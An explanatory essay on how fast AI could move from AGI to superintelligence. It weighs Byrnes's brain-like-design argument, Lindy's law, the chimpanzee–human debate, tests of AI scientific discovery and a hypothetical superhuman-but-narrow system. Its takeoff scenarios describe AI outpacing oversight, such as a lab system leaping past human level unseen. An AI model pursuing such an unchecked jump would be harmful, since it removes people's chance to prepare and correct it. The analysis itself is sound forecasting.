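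4. Most of the work comes before the method is good for anything. Going from there to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.

The last step depends on how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating what people write, which quickly brings it close to human knowledge but gives it no clear way to go further. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at chess and Go. If it can reach human understanding that way, Byrnes sees no reason for it to stop there.

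Recursive self-improvement is optional in this story. Bostrom's 2014 book gives a rough formula for the speed of a takeoff:

rate of improvement = research effort / difficulty of improving the AI

Someone who holds the scaling view might expect effort to rise a hundredfold and difficulty tenfold, making progress ten times faster. On Byrnes's view, progress would speed up by the same amount without any extra effort if the new design makes improvement ten times easier.

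The estimate of training compute matters most, and it is a guess based on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes. It is a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations instead of 2 × 10²⁵. Ten data-centre chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that training in about 23 days. Byrnes thinks that if so little compute is enough, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence.

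A commenter on the essay replies that even a simple method can take a long time to get working. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet they took years of research. Somebody would also build an inefficient version of the new design first, on a huge cluster of chips and perhaps combined with a language model. If that version needed 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain, and algorithms became three to six times as efficient each year, reducing its compute needs to the brain's level would take roughly four to six years.

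The commenter also estimates from AlphaZero's record at Go that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times the compute. How long that takes depends on how much spare hardware exists. Suppose a laboratory owns 100,000 chips, its effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the new design needs a 300-fold increase:

| Chips the first human-level version needs | Increase available at once | Wait for the rest |
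|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000-fold | None |
| 1,000 | 100-fold | 6 months |
| 100,000 | None | 2.5 years |

Byrnes argues that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets a design become impressive but then holds it back despite hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that would be. Based on the table, one possibility is that the first version might already use all the available chips. Nobody can know this before building one, so his two-year limit deserves much less confidence than his claim that a better method exists.

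A missing design may not be far away, either. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting T more. The chance that a new design ends the current one's run within t years is then:

t / (T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important invention is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, within three years, and 50% within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Developers spent much of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, but after a new invention laboratories could use chips they already own.

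Lindy's law is crude, since it ignores how hard the problem is and whether the next big invention is the one AGI needs. It is still a good reply to the argument that AGI is decades away because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander expects the new design to start roughly where language models stop and improve at the same rate, so he and Byrnes disagree about whether capabilities will jump.

### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

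Yudkowsky bases his argument for a sudden jump on evolution. Bees build hives and beavers build dams because they evolved those particular skills. A person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans and chimpanzees separated only about 6 million years ago, around 1% of the time since the first nervous systems appeared. Since the split, changes to the brain have made people better at almost everything, including skills that no ancestor had ever needed.

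Yudkowsky infers that very different tasks rely on many of the same mental abilities. A ship's captain and a blacksmith, for example, both plan in stages and correct their movements as they go. If AI lacks one of these shared abilities, adding it could improve the system at thousands of tasks at once. A laboratory's AI might then go from roughly a chimpanzee's intelligence to far beyond a human's without the laboratory selling any system in between.

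The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this in 2008, thinks capability comes mostly from many separate parts, such as facts, tools, habits and small improvements in technique. On this view, the human advantage over chimpanzees is mostly cultural, and no single insight would put one AI project ahead of the rest of the world. The project would still lack thousands of parts that other people had made, and it would do better to trade for them.

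An advantage built on culture doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, though. If the missing capability is whatever lets people make good use of written knowledge, a new kind of AI that had it could start by reading what humanity took many thousands of years to accumulate.

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano replies that evolution hardly selected for technological ability in chimpanzees' ancestors, because they gained little from it. An easy improvement in that ability could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI developers, by contrast, are always looking for useful abilities, so they make the easy improvements early. He concludes that before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that is already changing the economy.

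Christiano's "slow" scenario is still fast. He expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, about six times the usual rate today.

The history of language models fits Hanson's and Christiano's views better than Yudkowsky's. General ability rose over several years through many improvements, and companies sold each version. But this history is weaker evidence about a design that hardly anyone is working on. Byrnes concedes that valuable inventions rarely sit undiscovered for long, and offers wheels on suitcases as an exception. AI is very different from suitcases, though, because thousands of researchers are looking for ways to improve it.

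His argument about the market is stronger. A new design won't attract much money or attention until it can do something language models can't, and language models can now do a great deal. Weaker versions would probably come first, as Christiano says, but they could be commercially worthless and known only to a few specialists. Gradual progress in the laboratory could then look sudden to everyone else.

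### A ceiling made of human concepts

The structural view can also imply a limit. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind proposes an *abstraction barrier*, which *From AGI to ASI* lists among the possible obstacles to superintelligence. Current models learn mainly from human work, in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force, species and debt. A model can combine these concepts in new ways, but it may be unable to form new basic ones from raw observations, in which case it would be superhuman only in speed and memory.

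The paper gives the example of a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, in which the only scientific knowledge is from before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That is probably true, but no person alive in 1600 could have done it either. Going from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity took many scientists 228 years. The model in the thought experiment also lacks observations as well as concepts. Nobody before Newton knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than his laws predict, and a model can't deduce that from old books. It is much less obvious that a large group of models would fail if they had telescopes, laboratories and time, which would be a fairer comparison.

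Michael Hla tried a small version of the experiment in *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, training a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900. Given experimental results from the period, the model once concluded that light comes in separate pieces, which is close to quantum theory. It also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. Its training used roughly 1,300 times less compute than Chinchilla's, so its failures are weak evidence about large models, and its one good guess might have been luck.

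Testing a large modern model is harder because its training data already contains the answers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a 20-billion-parameter model could pick, from each pair of explanations, the one that reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein's relativity reinterpreted Lorentz's work on the aether. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Episode | With real names | With names disguised |
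|---|---|---|
| Relativity | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| **All** | **87%** | **48%** |

The model could apparently still recognise relativity from its formula. In the other episodes, it no longer succeeded without the names, which suggests that it was remembering history. But it also scored 83% on the invented episodes, which it could not have remembered, so meaningful names must also help in some other way. These results come from one fairly small model on five episodes, and choosing between two explanations is much easier than inventing one.

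Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a stricter test. An expert committee would secretly choose a past breakthrough and give the AI only the knowledge available before it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) adds the option of artificial worlds, whose hidden laws the AI could not have learned from a textbook. If AI found simple theories in those worlds but made no comparable advance in real physics, the reason might be that the theories left to find in real physics are too complex or too hard to test. In an early trial with invented physics, three models that are now out of date (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) together passed 6 of 15 attempts in a world where force equals mass times velocity, and none of 15 in a more complicated one.

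*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tries to derive a mathematical limit on how often a language model makes discoveries, which it defines as true statements absent from the training data. If true statements are very rare among the unseen ones, and the data don't make any particular unseen statement much likelier than the rest, discoveries make up at most about e^(−m) of the model's output, where m measures how rare those true statements are. If m is 20, the limit is about one in 500 million.

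This result depends mainly on the condition that no unseen statement stands out, but good scientists use data to find the ones that do. A low success rate also matters less when statements can be checked quickly. A model that can test 500 million statements with a proof checker would probably still find something. In physics or medicine, where each test may take months, the same rate would be too low to be useful.

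*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a different argument, that some discoveries require breaking the rules of the existing theory. Its example is Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off unlimited energy, an error too large to patch. Planck assumed instead that energy comes in fixed amounts, though nothing in classical mechanics suggested this. The paper also cites Tom Zahavy, who makes a similar argument about Einstein and suggests that world models might give AI the missing physical understanding. If that works, the barrier is another missing capability rather than a permanent limit.

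Lerchner's case for permanence is philosophical. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that a physical process counts as computation only because some experiencing agent has divided it into meaningful symbols. In *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Bishop finds earlier versions of this argument in the work of John Searle and others. Both papers are about whether computation can produce consciousness. Even if it can't, it might still produce science. If an unconscious program found a new variable and used it to predict experiments better than any existing theory, it would have given physicists a new concept, whether or not the program understood it.

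### What the mathematical results show

*From AGI to ASI* uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing way of thinking, and creating a new one. The paper places AI's theorem-proving in the first two categories. The question behind the Riemann hypothesis also belongs there, since Riemann stated it using existing concepts.

A proof can introduce new concepts while answering an old question, though. Lean can't be used to determine whether a definition in 17 million lines is an important new idea. One sign would be that mathematicians use a definition from the proof on unrelated problems. Even that would be only partial evidence against the barrier, because mathematics doesn't require extracting concepts from raw sights, sounds or measurements.

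The proof does count against the idea that human concepts limit AI to roughly human achievements. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years, so an AI limited to human concepts may be able to go much further with them than people have, even though a mathematician guided this attempt.

For the same reason, the barrier is a smaller obstacle to superintelligence than it sounds. To meet the definition in *From AGI to ASI*, a system has to outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Most research fields don't produce anything like quantum theory in a given decade, so a system that never invented a basic concept might still outperform the experts in most fields, though it would lose in the few where a new concept was the main achievement.

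The paper suggests that large groups of AI systems might get around the barrier even if each one stays near the human level. But if every copy lacks the same ability, a million copies might lack it too. New concepts would also need testing against the physical world, so progress could be limited by how fast experiments can be run.

### Superhuman without being an AGI

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, has argued that AI could become very powerful without becoming an AGI. He points out that language models are general in that developers can train them for an immense range of tasks, but they are much less general in their ability to work out something new during use. Such systems might become extremely powerful in some fields while staying far below human level in others. Sotala doubts the arguments for AGI arriving soon, but he thinks that asking only when it will arrive distracts from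 what these less general systems could do.

Osprey is a hypothetical system of this kind. It outperforms every person at 900 of 1,000 cognitive tasks, including mathematics, programming, chip design and AI research. On the other 100, all of which involve getting to know a particular workplace or person over several months, it does worse than the median adult. Whether it counts as a superintelligence depends on the definition:

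| Definition | Is Osprey a superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's, in 1998 and 2014 | No, because 90% of tasks is not "virtually all", and the gaps probably include social skills |
| *From AGI to ASI* | No, even if it outperforms the whole field of mathematics |
| Level 5 of the Levels of AGI | Probably, because it beats everyone at most tasks, unless learning new tasks has to include learning over months |
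| A very high score on Legg and Hutter's formula | Unclear, because the score depends on how much weight goes to environments that reward long learning |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | No, because it can't adapt to exceed people at every human task |

Daniel wouldn't even call Osprey an AGI, yet it could produce most of the scientific advances people expect from superintelligence. It could also research the ability it lacks, continual learning. If human researchers would need 20 years to find a method and Osprey works ten times as fast, it would need two years, or somewhat longer if experiments slowed it down. Adding that method to a system already superhuman at 900 tasks might then produce AGI and superintelligence in the same month.

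The takeoff would have lasted a few weeks by Daniel's definition and two years by Omar's, since Omar would have called Osprey an AGI from the start. A government that waited until AI met Daniel's definition of AGI to prepare for superintelligence would have almost no time left, even though AI had been leading research for two years.

This scenario's weak point is its assumption that AI research is one of Osprey's 900 strengths, since good research judgement may itself take months to build up. In Epoch AI's tests, agents fell far short of human researchers at inventing a training technique. If that gap persists, AI could transform mathematics and engineering for years without discovering how to develop the capability it lacks.

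### Route, date and speed

Neither view of the route to AGI determines when AGI will arrive or how quickly superintelligence will follow. In the table below, "early" means AGI arrives before 2035, and "fast" means superintelligence follows within three years. The placements are approximate because the people in the table define AGI differently.

| Route and date of AGI | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
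|---|---|---|
| Scaling, early | Kokotajlo, who gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a better than even chance | Kurzweil, who forecasts human-level AI by 2029 and a "Singularity" in 2045 |
| Scaling, late | No well-known proponent | Erdil comes closest, because he expects full automation only after 2035 and isn't confident that there will be a software-only singularity |
| New capability, early | Byrnes, if his design arrives near the start of his range, in 2030 | LeCun, who has put human-level AI within about a decade and expects gradual progress |
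| New capability, late | Byrnes, if it arrives nearer 2050 | Hanson, who expects AI to improve through many separate parts |

The cell is probably empty for a reason. If scaling takes until after 2035 to produce AGI, the most likely reason is that extra compute has brought smaller gains than people hoped, which would also slow the step to superintelligence. If AGI needs a new design, it can arrive late because nobody has thought of that design yet, and such a delay doesn't indicate how fast the design will improve once somebody has.
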